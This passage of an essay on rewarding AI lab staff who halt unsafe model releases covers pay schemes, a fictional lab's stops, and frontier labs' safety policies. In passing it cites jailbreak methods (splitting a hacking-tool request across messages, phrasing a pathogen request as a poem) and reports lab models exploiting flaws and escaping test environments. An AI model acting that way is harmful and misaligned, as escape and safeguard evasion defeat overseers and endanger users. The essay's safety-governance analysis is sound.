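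A contributor to The Medicine Maker, a trade publication, recalls a meeting about a drug with worrying data. Some colleagues wanted to apply to begin human trials without another toxicity study, which would take time and might produce more bad news. The company also had a yearly quota of applications. The contributor thought the quota irrelevant and wanted the company either to drop the drug or to run the study, since "truth-seeking is more important than progression-seeking". *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses "quick-kill" strategies, which move the decision to end a project to an earlier stage. Both sources support removing rewards for progress, but they are much weaker evidence that companies can successfully pay people for finding the truth.

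A hold-harmless rule has two gaps. It doesn't affect the share price or the status that comes from a famous launch, and it gives testers no reason to search hard for problems.

The economist Gustavo Manso's theory in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) bears on the second gap. It concerns a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one that will probably fail at first but could turn out better. Ordinary performance pay favours the familiar method. To encourage the new one, the employer should tolerate or even reward early failure, reward later success and offer job security. Someone who fails early and succeeds later should earn more than someone who succeeds early and fails later, because early success is more likely with the familiar method.

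In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory with 379 people who each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager recommended a fairly good location and recipe, but the best location was elsewhere and needed a very different recipe. Among people paid a share of profits throughout, 40% ended up in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those paid a share of profits only from the last ten rounds. People on the fixed wage explored a lot, but only 55% kept careful track of their results, compared with 82% of those whose pay depended on the later rounds. When people paid for the later rounds were also told that the game would end early if they did badly, the share finding the best location fell from 80% to 45%. Promising them a payment if the game ended early raised that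 share to 65%.

Looking for dangers in a model is similar, in that most attempts take time and find nothing. Like the fixed wage, a hold-harmless rule frees people to look, but more of them will look carelessly than if good searching brought a reward. The results on early termination support the contractual protection against dismissal described earlier. But unlike a good lemonade seller, who eventually earns more, an engineer who is right to stop a release never has a visible success to show for it. A lab has to reward something it can see instead, such as a finding that another team reproduces or a decision that reviewers grade highly.

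### Recognition

Thanks from a senior person, such as the ceremony on the aircraft carrier or von Braun's champagne, cost very little. A lab can give them within a day, even to somebody whose warning turned out to be wrong, without creating a financial reason to raise false alarms. They can also mean a lot to people. Astro Teller runs X, a laboratory for speculative inventions owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots* (Teller, 2016), he says he saw a team of patent lawyers weep with happiness over a trophy.

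Recognition does little if promotions keep going to the people who launch products. It can also identify someone who called for a stop and would rather stay anonymous, so the lab should ask first.

Some hospitals give "good catch" awards, often a certificate or a small prize, to staff who report near misses, meaning errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Good before-and-after figures for the awards themselves are hard to find. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes a related scheme that gave nurses on two units feedback about their reports. Weekly reports rose from four to ten, and the share describing near misses rose from 6.25% to 47%, so near-miss reports went from about one a month to nearly five a week.

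The increase is striking, but the trial was small and the nurses knew about it. Counts of reports are also hard to interpret. Edmondson found this with drug errors, and *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) raises the same problem with near misses. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) notes that government regulators in England use incident reports to assess hospitals. A hospital that persuades its staff to report more could therefore look more dangerous than others.

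For an AI lab, the feedback is probably the part most worth copying. One nurse saw it as an advantage that all staff received follow-up reports. A tester who reports an odd result and hears within a week what happened to it has a reason to report the next one, with or without a prize.

### Promotion reviews

A promotion is worth more than most bonuses because the higher salary continues every year. If a promotion adds $50,000 a year to an engineer's pay and stopping a launch delays it by a year, the engineer loses $50,000, which few one-off awards would make up.

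A lab could let engineers put a decision record and its grade in their promotion file, and tell the promotion committee to treat that work as equal to a launch of similar importance. This would help people like the Google engineer who spent weeks rescuing a teammate's launch and had little to show for it. But committees are used to judging what somebody built. They may also not be allowed to read a record that describes how to misuse the model, so someone with clearance would have to summarise it. And many good testers will go for years without finding a reason to stop a release. Careful approvals, and sound warnings that the lab overruled, should therefore count as much in the file as stops do.

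Microsoft tried a broader version in 2024, when it added security to the priorities that every employee discusses in performance reviews. GeekWire reports that these priorities influence bonuses but that Microsoft didn't say how much the change could affect pay. According to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*, 50,000 employees had taken part in the company's security academy. The turnout shows that staff paid attention, but attending a course is much easier than holding up a colleague's product, and attendance figures don't measure whether the products became safer.

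### Team goals

Many technology teams set quarterly goals. A team with the goal "Release the model by October" fails if it stops the release. It could instead aim to "Reach a sound decision on releasing the model by October", which it can meet whether or not it releases the model. Changing the goal also changes what an engineer's colleagues want, which may matter more than a private bonus.

X has gone further than most organisations. Teller says that when a team ends its own project, he brings the team on stage and tells everyone else that it did more for innovation that quarter than any of them. The team members get bonuses, a holiday and their choice of what to work on next. He admits that other staff felt "quite ripped off" at first, because they were still working hard on projects that hadn't failed, but by about the tenth time the practice seemed normal.

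Teller describes temporarily managing a group of about 30 people who couldn't decide whether to continue their project. He asked who would spend the next 18 years on it if necessary, and only he raised his hand. He left the room, and three hours later the group told him that the project was good but not great. By his account, all but one or two of them stayed at Alphabet. He also says he could already sense where things were heading, so the group may have worked out what he thought.

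In Jeremy Utley's podcast episode *Judging The Experiment, Not The Outcome with Dr. Astro Teller*, Teller explains that X judges people on how well they chose an experiment, how cheaply they ran it and how honestly they read the results. This is close to judging a release decision on what people knew at the time.

X offers little evidence that the bonuses work. In DLD's 2025 article *Radical Innovation*, Teller is still praising a team that proposed ending its own project, and he estimates that X has evaluated about 2,000 ideas in 15 years. He says the system works, "or I wouldn't keep doing it", but there is no comparison with a similar laboratory that paid no such bonuses. Ending a project can also still be painful, even when colleagues applaud. In X's *Moonshot Compost*, a project leader calls winding down their own project the most painful process of their career.

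An AI lab would also find this harder than X does. X expects about 99% of its ideas to fail, and ending one saves Alphabet money, while a lab that stops a release may give up revenue from a model that works. X's teams also end their own projects, whereas a tester at a lab usually stops somebody else's. Letting people choose their next project is still worth copying. People who have lost a famous launch could be first in line to work on the lab's next important model, which would make up for some of the status they missed.

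### Cash awards

The SEC runs one of the best-known cash reward schemes for whistleblowers. According to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), people qualify if they voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. They share between 10% and 30% of the money, so even a small award can exceed $100,000.

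Payment is far from certain. Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents whistleblowers, reports that the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in the 2025 fiscal year, down from $255 million the year before. The commission denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August it had awarded over $88 million to 25 people. Whistleblower Network News' totals give a mean award of about $3.5 million, up from $1.25 million in 2025, although the outlet calls the average a historic low. A few very large awards probably raised the mean while most people received less.

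The dismissed engineer in the earlier example lost $2.2 million. If that engineer had a one-in-ten chance of receiving 20% of the sanctions, the sanctions would need to be $110 million for the expected award to cover the loss. Outside awards are therefore a poor substitute for protection against dismissal.

The amounts paid also don't show how many recipients would have come forward without payment. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) found in a laboratory experiment that money made participants significantly more likely to report law-breaking, and that it didn't substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting other people's approval or disapproval.

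Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The incentives matrix*, reached a more cautious conclusion. They used experimental surveys to compare how rewards, legal duties, protections and liability would affect employees' willingness to report illegal conduct. When people already thought the conduct was seriously wrong, money could be unnecessary and might even make them less willing to report it. The size of the reward mattered more when people felt less strongly that the conduct was wrong. Participants were responding to imagined cases, so the results don't directly contradict those of Butler and colleagues, whose participants had real money at stake. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that very small rewards fail to motivate people and very large ones can reduce whistleblowing.

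If Feldman and Lobel are right, cash would add least when a tester believes a model could help kill many people. It would be more useful for tedious work that stirs no strong feelings, such as running the same test 400 times.

A lab can't use the SEC's method of payment to reward stops, because a stopped release produces no proven violation and no fine to share. A lab that waited for proof of harm would never pay. Paying for every stop would repeat the mistake of the Florida court that paid psychiatrists more for one finding than for the other. It would be safer to give a cash award to anyone who finds a fault, provided that an independent team can reproduce it and specialists who don't know who found it rate it as serious. The amount would be the same whether or not the lab stopped the release.

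### Executive pay and equity

Executives made or announced most of the publicly known stops, so changing their pay could have the largest effect. After a series of security breaches, Microsoft promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress with security plans and milestones. ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the promise covered one-third of the "individual performance" portion of their bonuses. A board committee would review each executive's work on security, with input from an independent third party.

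The outside opinion is a good feature because executives shouldn't grade themselves. Whether the security portion of the bonus is large enough depends on what else they own. Suppose an executive has a $3 million bonus, half of it is for individual performance, and one-third of that half, or $500,000, depends on security. If the executive also holds $60 million in shares and a launch raises the price by 5%, the gain is $3 million, six times the security portion.

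Shares can also make executives reluctant to give up on a project. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, found that drug companies were much less likely to end a project when the previous phase of its trials had finished late, although the delays were unrelated to various measures of the project's quality. The effect was stronger when the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, and when the chief executive had started the project. This extra commitment did not predict more adverse effects from the drugs on the market, perhaps because a regulator still had to approve them. An AI lab's chief executive often holds a lot of equity and may have announced the next model personally. Most AI releases also don't need a regulator's approval.

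A lab can reduce the problem by making executives wait to sell their shares. If they can't sell for five years, a harm discovered after 18 months still costs them money. Manso also recommends long vesting periods, along with protection for managers who do badly at first. The safety part of a bonus should depend on how outside reviewers grade decisions to release and decisions to stop. It shouldn't depend on a year without an incident, which may just be luck, or on a target number of stops, which would encourage needless ones. The board should choose the reviewers, because executives would choose people who like them.

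### Finding, stopping and fixing

A stop usually involves several people. Suppose a tester discovers that a model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen if the request is written as a poem. A senior colleague stops the release, and engineers on another team spend three weeks building a filter. If the lab gives a single award for the stop, it will probably go to the senior colleague, because that decision was the most visible part. The next tester may then keep a finding private until they are confident enough to call for a stop themselves.

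The lab should therefore reward each contribution separately.

| Contribution | What should earn credit | What should not affect the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | A specific, reproducible and serious finding | Whether it led to a stop |
| Calling or ruling on the stop | A well-graded decision | Whether the release went ahead |
| Fixing the problem | A fix that passes independent tests | Whether the fix rescued the launch date |
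| Building the model | The quality of the work up to the gate | Whether the model launched |

Without such a division, the people who fix the problem are likely to get most of the credit. Their work has a beginning, an end and a measurable result, and it lets the launch go ahead. The firms that Repenning and Sterman studied also favoured people who fixed problems this way. To avoid this, the lab can settle the finder's award when the independent team confirms the finding, before anyone knows whether a fix will work.

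Testers also need a reason to report their own oversights. Levitt and Snyder note that independent auditors have no incentive to hide bad news, because they didn't cause it, but that an auditor who discovers an error in their own earlier work does have an incentive to hide it. A tester who approved a model in March and notices in May that they missed a danger may likewise be tempted to keep quiet. The lab should credit the tester's report as it would anyone else's.

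### Whether a stop should earn more than a release

Even if engineers earn the same whether they launch a model or stop it, they face some pressure to launch. Colleagues want their model out, shares may rise, and a well-known product helps an engineer find the next job. A bonus for stopping a release could in principle offset these pressures, but they vary from person to person and nobody can measure them, so any single bonus would be too small for some engineers and too large for others. A bonus that was too large would give engineers a financial reason to stop safe models.

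A bonus would also make warnings less informative. In the previous section's example, eight of the 107 models that the test flagged were dangerous, a risk of 7.5%. If the lab instead relied on equally accurate testers and offered them a bonus for each stop, they might catch nine of the ten dangerous models instead of eight, but also call for stops on 30% of the safe ones instead of 10%. They would then flag 306 models, and the risk that a flagged model was dangerous would fall to 2.9%, barely above the threshold for stopping. Reviewers would reasonably start to doubt the testers, including those with strong evidence.

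The better choice is to reward good decisions whether they are to release or to stop, but the lab must first remove the penalty for stopping. If a launch is still worth $80,000 and the lab adds $10,000 for any well-graded decision, a good release earns $90,000 and a good stop earns $10,000, so the gap is still $80,000. Once a hold-harmless rule has closed that gap, the $10,000 gives people a reason to think carefully.

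One objection is that most decisions are routine releases, so nearly all the money would go to people who approved something obvious. The lab can limit the awards to difficult decisions, such as those where a test flagged the model or somebody dissented. Reviewers should decide which cases qualify before they see what the lab did. Releasing a flagged model could then still earn an award if the problem was properly fixed first.

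Recognition can slightly favour caution without making it profitable to call a stop. If the lab still approves models for release after they miss limits it set in advance, equal pay and thanks are evidently not enough. The lab could then try small payments for one year for stops that reviewers uphold, and end them if the share of stops upheld falls sharply.

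## Running the scheme and spotting when it fails

Suppose a lab with 600 technical staff adopts rewards of this kind and plans 12 releases in its first year, each with one release gate. The lab and its figures are fictional.

### The rules and the money

The lab has a stop rule like the draft above and a hold-harmless rule that protects product teams' launch bonuses. It also sets aside a reward pool of $600,000, or $1,000 for each member of the technical staff. Launch bonuses total $9.6 million, based on 12 releases with 40 people on each and $20,000 per person. The reward pool is about 6% of that total.

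1. A finding that passes the independent checks described earlier earns $5,000. Several faults with the same cause count as one finding. Evidence that a suspected danger isn't real earns the same amount.
2. A fix that passes independent tests earns $5,000 for each of up to four engineers.
3. A hard decision that the graders rate highly earns $10,000 for each of up to four people, whether they decided to stop or to release.
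4. These awards also cover internal deployment and training.
5. Anyone can nominate a finding or a fix, including their own. Decisions need no nomination, because every call to stop, and every release of a model that failed a test, goes to the graders automatically.
6. Three graders judge each decision within two weeks. The board's safety committee appoints them. Two come from outside the lab, and none works with the teams involved.
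7. The lab pays decision awards within a month of the grade, and carries unspent money over to the next year.

Automatic referral helps people who would never nominate themselves and limits managers' power to favour people they like. If unspent money carries over, nobody has to find winners in December to use up the budget.

### A stop in March and a stop in September

On 2 March, three days before the gate for a new coding model, a tester splits a request for a hacking tool into five innocent-looking messages. The model writes a working tool in 14 of 50 attempts (28%). Months earlier, the lab had set a limit of 5%, so the tester calls a stop that afternoon.

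The reviewers repeat the test overnight and get a working tool in 31 of 100 attempts. On 4 March they uphold the stop and write down that it will end when the rate falls below 5% in 500 fresh attempts. Similarly, when Anthropic moved staff to security work in 2026, each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, Axios reports. In the fictional lab, engineers build a filter that cuts the rate to 11 in 500, and the model comes out on 24 March, 19 days late.

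The graders meet on 12 March, before anyone knows whether the filter will work, and rate the decision to stop highly. The tester receives $5,000 for the finding and $10,000 for the call to stop. The three reviewers get $10,000 each. Four engineers get $5,000 each once the filter has passed its tests. In June, criminals use the same trick on a rival's model to break into a chain of clinics. Nobody's award changes, even though the stop now looks plainly right.

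On 8 September, two days before another gate, a biologist reports that a new model scored 71% on a test of virus engineering. The lab's limit is 60%, and the previous model scored 38%. The reviewers rerun the test, get the same result, and on 11 September uphold the stop until outside specialists can write new questions. A week later the graders rate this decision highly too.

Then a data engineer finds that most of the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. The model scores only 40% on the new questions, and the lab releases it on 26 September, 16 days late. At $1 million a day, this false stop has cost $16 million. The biologist keeps the $10,000 for the call, because a full search of the training data took 11 days and nobody could have finished one before the gate. The data engineer gets the $5,000 for a finding, because that evidence ended the stop.

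A lab that paid by results would have rewarded the tester in June and given the biologist nothing, which is a reason not to reopen the September grade, although some managers will want to.

By the end of the year, staff have called seven stops. Reviewers upheld these two and cleared the other five within three days, and all 12 models have been released. Six hard decisions, including four to release, earned good grades, and the awards for them cost $240,000. Awards for 22 findings and for fixes by 18 engineers cost another $200,000, and the remaining $160,000 carries over.

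### Paying by the stop

If the lab paid $15,000 for each upheld stop instead, it would probably get more stops even if nobody invented a danger. A tester who finds a fault six weeks before a gate can report it at once, so that engineers fix it without a stop, or keep quiet until the last day and collect the money. If the tester waits, the fault is still real and the reviewers are right to uphold the stop, but the lab has paid for a delay it could have avoided. Test logs can expose this by showing when the tester first saw the fault. The lab can remove the reason to wait by paying for the finding, however early it comes.

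Counting reports can do harm even without a cash reward. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), everyone on Transocean's rigs had to submit a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour they had seen. Crew members said the daily requirement produced needless cards that drowned out real concerns, and that safety meetings focused on the number of cards instead of their content. Some also hesitated to write candid cards for fear of discipline or reprisals.

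At an AI lab, the equivalent sign would be more reports, with a smaller share that specialists rate as serious. The lab should then drop any target for the number of reports and have somebody read a sample of them.

### Bonuses for a quiet year

A lab can make the opposite mistake by paying a bonus for every year without an incident. At BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005, bonuses depended on low rates of injury and illness. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an independent panel's later finding that workers there feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO estimated that 22% of American manufacturers had bonuses of this type in 2010. Several of the experts it interviewed thought these bonuses discourage reporting, especially when an injury is easy to hide and the reward is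 large. If one report costs the whole team its bonus, colleagues add to the pressure not to report.

Little research has tested whether incentive schemes discourage reporting. GAO reviewed 26 studies of workplace safety, and only two of them tested whether such schemes affect reporting. Neither found an effect, but only one looked at bonuses for low injury rates, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. Three other studies found that incentive schemes lowered injury rates, but the rates would also have fallen if workers had stopped reporting injuries. A different kind of policy, drug testing after accidents, seemed to discourage staff at a large retail chain from reporting minor injuries. A lab that searched a tester's messages after every call to stop a release might likewise discourage testers from making those calls.

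The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law, acted without waiting for better studies. In 2012 it warned employers about schemes that discourage workers from reporting injuries, because the law forbids discriminating against those who do, according to Claims Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012).

Even an accurate count can measure the wrong thing. Transocean told investors that 2010, the year of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history", as ENR's *Executives of Firm in Gulf Oil Spill Get ‘Safety’ Bonuses* (2011) reports. The safety part of its executives' bonuses depended on the rate of injuries and the potential severity of incidents, with no explicit measure of catastrophic risks such as a blowout.

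For 2010 the formula gave 115% of the target payment for safety. The board's pay committee set one component to zero because of the deaths, but the payment was still 67.4% of the target. Safety counted for 20% of the total bonus under the 2009 rules. If the weight was the same in 2010, the committee's change reduced an executive's bonus by about 9.5% of its target. The chief executive, Steve Newman, received $374,062. After a public outcry, the executives donated their safety bonuses to the families of the dead.

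Newman had noticed the weakness himself. In September 2009 he wrote to senior managers, "I am not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion. He expected them to answer zero, and somebody could then ask how they knew. The head of an AI lab could ask product teams how many changes they had made to a model since its last safety test.

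Oil industry guidelines now also call for companies to track the upkeep of safety equipment and smaller events, such as an emergency shutdown system switching on. These events give more warning because they happen far more often than explosions. A lab could count overdue safety tests and the times a monitor blocked a model's attempt to leave its test environment. To detect suppressed reports, it can compare what testers report with what an independent team finds when it repeats a sample of passed tests. If reports fall while the independent team keeps finding faults, the lab should end the bonus.

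### What waiting costs

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide. It was already on sale in many other countries, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal. She had clear proof that she was right because other countries had allowed the drug to be sold, but hardly anyone who stops a product gets such proof.

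Critics of the FDA argue that excessive caution leaves no proof of the harm it does. If the agency takes two extra years to approve a good heart drug, some patients will die whom the drug would have saved, but their families will never know. An official who approves a harmful drug can expect angry families and a congressional hearing, so officials are always tempted to ask for one more trial. Defenders reply that careful review keeps out useless and dangerous drugs, and that the agency can speed up urgent ones. Both delayed approvals and bad approvals do harm, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much.

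A lab that has just had a disaster, or that praises every stop, could become too cautious, though AI labs mostly have the opposite bias. The $16 million cost of the September stop may not include losses to users, such as the two weeks a vaccine researcher lost. A lab should worry if reviewers keep extending stops without new evidence, or if most stops end with no change to the model or its safeguards. It can have someone from the product side estimate in the decision record what users lose each week, and ask the graders to mark down any stop that continued after the evidence stopped supporting it. The fictional lab's award for evidence that ends a stop also helps.

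### Rival teams and press releases

When two teams want the same chips, one has a selfish reason to stop the other's model if that would free computing time. The lab should look for people who repeatedly stop the same team's work over faults that nobody can reproduce. But it shouldn't bar rivals from calling a stop, because they may understand the model better than anyone else outside the team. It can require callers to declare any competing interest, and keep the stopped team's computing time reserved until the review ends so that rivals don't gain computing time from the stop.

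Executives can also use a stop for publicity. When Amodei called for stricter AI rules in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A stop may be for show if the press office drafted the announcement before the reviewers ruled, or if the "delayed" model never had a launch date. A lab can protect itself by sending the decision record to an outside auditor before announcing anything.

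### Models that stay inside the lab

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pre-release models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the breach surprised OpenAI officials. But *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks earlier, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. A scheme that rewarded only stopped releases would have paid nothing to an engineer who got the tests halted over those signs, even though halting them might have prevented the breach.

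Withholding a model from the public may not prevent its riskiest uses. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal models may be able to edit experimental code or launch training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls the idea that internal models have fewer safeguards speculative, because outsiders can't see how labs run them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models may only ever be used inside a lab, and so never reach a release gate.

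A lab that withholds a model from release still gets much of the model's value by using it internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development. Anthropic also reported that the preview version made its staff four times as productive on average. Executives could therefore win praise for holding back a model that was speeding up work on its successor.

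Labs have started to pause internal work, as they did with training over the summer. Anthropic also plans to experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a frontier model to help train future ones, according to Johnson.

The fictional lab's rewards cover internal use, but the lab also needs to set when it will review that use. Kwon and Casper observe that internal models change continuously, without the release dates that would prompt a fresh assessment. The lab could hold an internal gate review whenever a model gains a new permission, such as editing training code, and at least every 90 days. It would also help to track some of the things Charnock and colleagues list for labs to disclose, including how long models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If staff use a model more after it is stopped than before, the lab has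 probably withheld the product without removing much of the risk.

### Five figures to watch

The fictional lab tracks five indicators. At a 2012 U.S. Chemical Safety Board hearing, specialists advised companies to avoid using too many indicators, choose ones that workers recognise as important, and check them against other evidence such as surveys.

| Indicator | First year | What should prompt questions |
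|---|---|---|
| Stops called per gate | 7 for 12 gates, or about 0.6 | None all year, or a jump after rewards change |
| Share of stops upheld | 2 of 7 | Almost none, or almost all |
| Time to restart | Five cleared within 3 days, two releases 16 and 19 days late | Reviews that take minutes, or stops that nobody revisits |
| Staff who kept a serious concern to themselves, from an anonymous survey | 34 of the 420 who answered | A rise, or a cluster in one team |
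| Callers promoted at the next review | None of 7, against 20% of comparable colleagues | A gap that lasts for years |

None of these measures has a single correct value. If reviewers uphold every stop, staff may be calling stops only when they feel certain and letting doubtful releases through. If reviewers uphold none, either the stops are poorly justified or the reviewers are too willing to approve releases. Someone has to read the decision records to find out which.

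The survey result is the most worrying in the table, because nearly five times as many people kept quiet as called a stop. The true number who kept quiet could be higher, since someone who is afraid to speak up may not trust an anonymous form either. The survey should also ask why people kept quiet. To keep respondents anonymous, the lab shouldn't publish separate results for very small teams.

### Seven calls and twelve releases

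As far as anyone knows, none of the 12 releases caused serious harm. By the same calculation as for the ten harmless releases earlier, this record rules out only serious-harm rates above about 22%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate were an alarming 5%, the lab would still have a 54% chance of a year without serious harm.

The other figures are also uncertain. With two of seven stops upheld, the long-run share could plausibly be from 4% to 71%. None of the seven callers was promoted, which looks like punishment, but if each had the same 20% chance as comparable colleagues, all seven would miss out 21% of the time (0.8^7). If this happened three years in a row, with seven different callers each year, the probability under fair treatment would be below 1%.

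The lab should therefore combine promotion results over several years. It should compare callers with colleagues who had the same job, grade and previous rating. It should also count people who left, since the figures could otherwise miss somebody who resigned in frustration. In the meantime, seven calls are few enough for the board's safety committee to read every record.

### Who sees the figures

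Some of these figures measure how managers behave, so managers shouldn't control who sees them. The people who compile them should send them to the board's safety committee every quarter without going through the chief executive. One speaker at the 2012 hearing warned that collecting such data is pointless and breeds cynicism unless directors understand and act on it. Staff should also see the totals and an account of each stop, approved by the person who called it.

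An outside auditor needs more, including the original records and the names behind the promotion figures. Brundage and colleagues propose audits whose full reports would go to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public could get an edited version. As an example of what outside scrutiny can find, Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

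Regulators should see at least the figures on internal use. California and New York already require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper find that neither state's law provides for independent verification. The lab's auditor could check the summaries against the decision records before the lab submits them.

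## What AI labs' current policies provide

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed rules on how they decide whether to release a model. Both companies leave the decision to executives and give ordinary staff no right to stop a release. Staff can raise concerns with their superiors, and the companies promise not to punish them for it.

The table compares these two labs with five others. The information on those five comes mainly from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies. Some of those companies may have revised their frameworks since.

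| Company | Who may stop a release | What protects staff who object | Does a stop earn credit? | What the company records or reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | Ban on retaliation for reporting a breach of its safety policy | No published reward | Public risk reports; quarterly updates to the board on staff reports |
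| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can overrule them | Ban on retaliation for good-faith concerns | No published reward | Reasons for major releases; internal tracking of staff concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies | Little in its framework | None known | Aims to tell governments about models that pose a serious public risk |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Ban on retaliation, anonymous reporting | None known for stops; security affects some pay | Publishes each model's risk classification |
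| Meta | A leadership team | Little in its framework | None known | Publishes documentation for its models |
| xAI | Not clearly stated | Promise of whistleblower protection | None known | Publishes the risks it covers |
| NVIDIA | Risk teams with authority to "intervene" | Little in its framework | None known | Keeps a list of hazards |

NVIDIA, which mainly makes chips, seems to come closest to giving staff the authority to stop a release. But Stelling and colleagues found that the company doesn't define the teams' roles, so "intervene" could mean anything from asking a question to cancelling a launch. None of the seven companies is known to publish a list of the releases it has stopped.

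### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Every three to six months the company publishes a risk report, which explains how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. Specialists at the company draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and how it should affect development and release.

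Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, usually hear about the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other labs already create.

The officer also approves individual development and release decisions, and so can presumably block one. Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. In February the officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief scientist. He knows the models well, but presumably also has a large financial stake in them. Under the draft stop rule, nobody whose pay depended on the launch could review a stop.

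Risk reports don't coincide with releases. When Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. If it concludes that a model used only inside the lab poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, so there is some kind of gate for internal use too.

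The July version also reduced the number of people who must see the full risk report. Previously Anthropic shared it with everyone who had ordinary security clearance. Now at least 200 employees must receive it, and the others get a version with a few passages removed. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change is sensible for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when the conclusions don't fit the evidence.

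Outside reviewers can make up for some of this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. An employee who shares METR's doubts can now cite a published review to support them.

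### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 3.0 of the policy, which removed the promise, Anthropic argues that if one lab paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful labs would set the pace. Kaplan told the newsletter Transformer that the company had hoped its commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet" (*The end of voluntary pauses*).

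Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate this type of policy, gave another reason, which matters more for designing incentives. He wrote that the old commitments had created pressure to understate models' capabilities in internal risk assessments. If a bad test result automatically halts work worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the people doing that work have a strong motive to find fault with the test.

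Any lab that sets limits in advance will face the same pressure. It could remove the consequence of crossing a limit, or keep the consequence and have people who don't gain from the launch run the tests, with a second team repeating a sample of the results. Karnofsky's account supports the claim that a strict rule can distort measurement when people's rewards conflict with it, but it doesn't show that the rule was what needed to change.

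Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, accepted that Anthropic's reasoning made sense on its own terms. But he objected to the company saying it "cannot" commit to certain practices alone, and thought "will not" was more accurate. He saw the change as an admission that voluntary commitments don't work. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Those decisions probably included where to work.

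Hashim is right about the wording, since a company can bind itself. Whether one company pausing alone would make the world safer is a separate question that depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has tested.

The current policy still contains two conditional promises to delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, a category that depends mainly on whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI research.

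1. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
2. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

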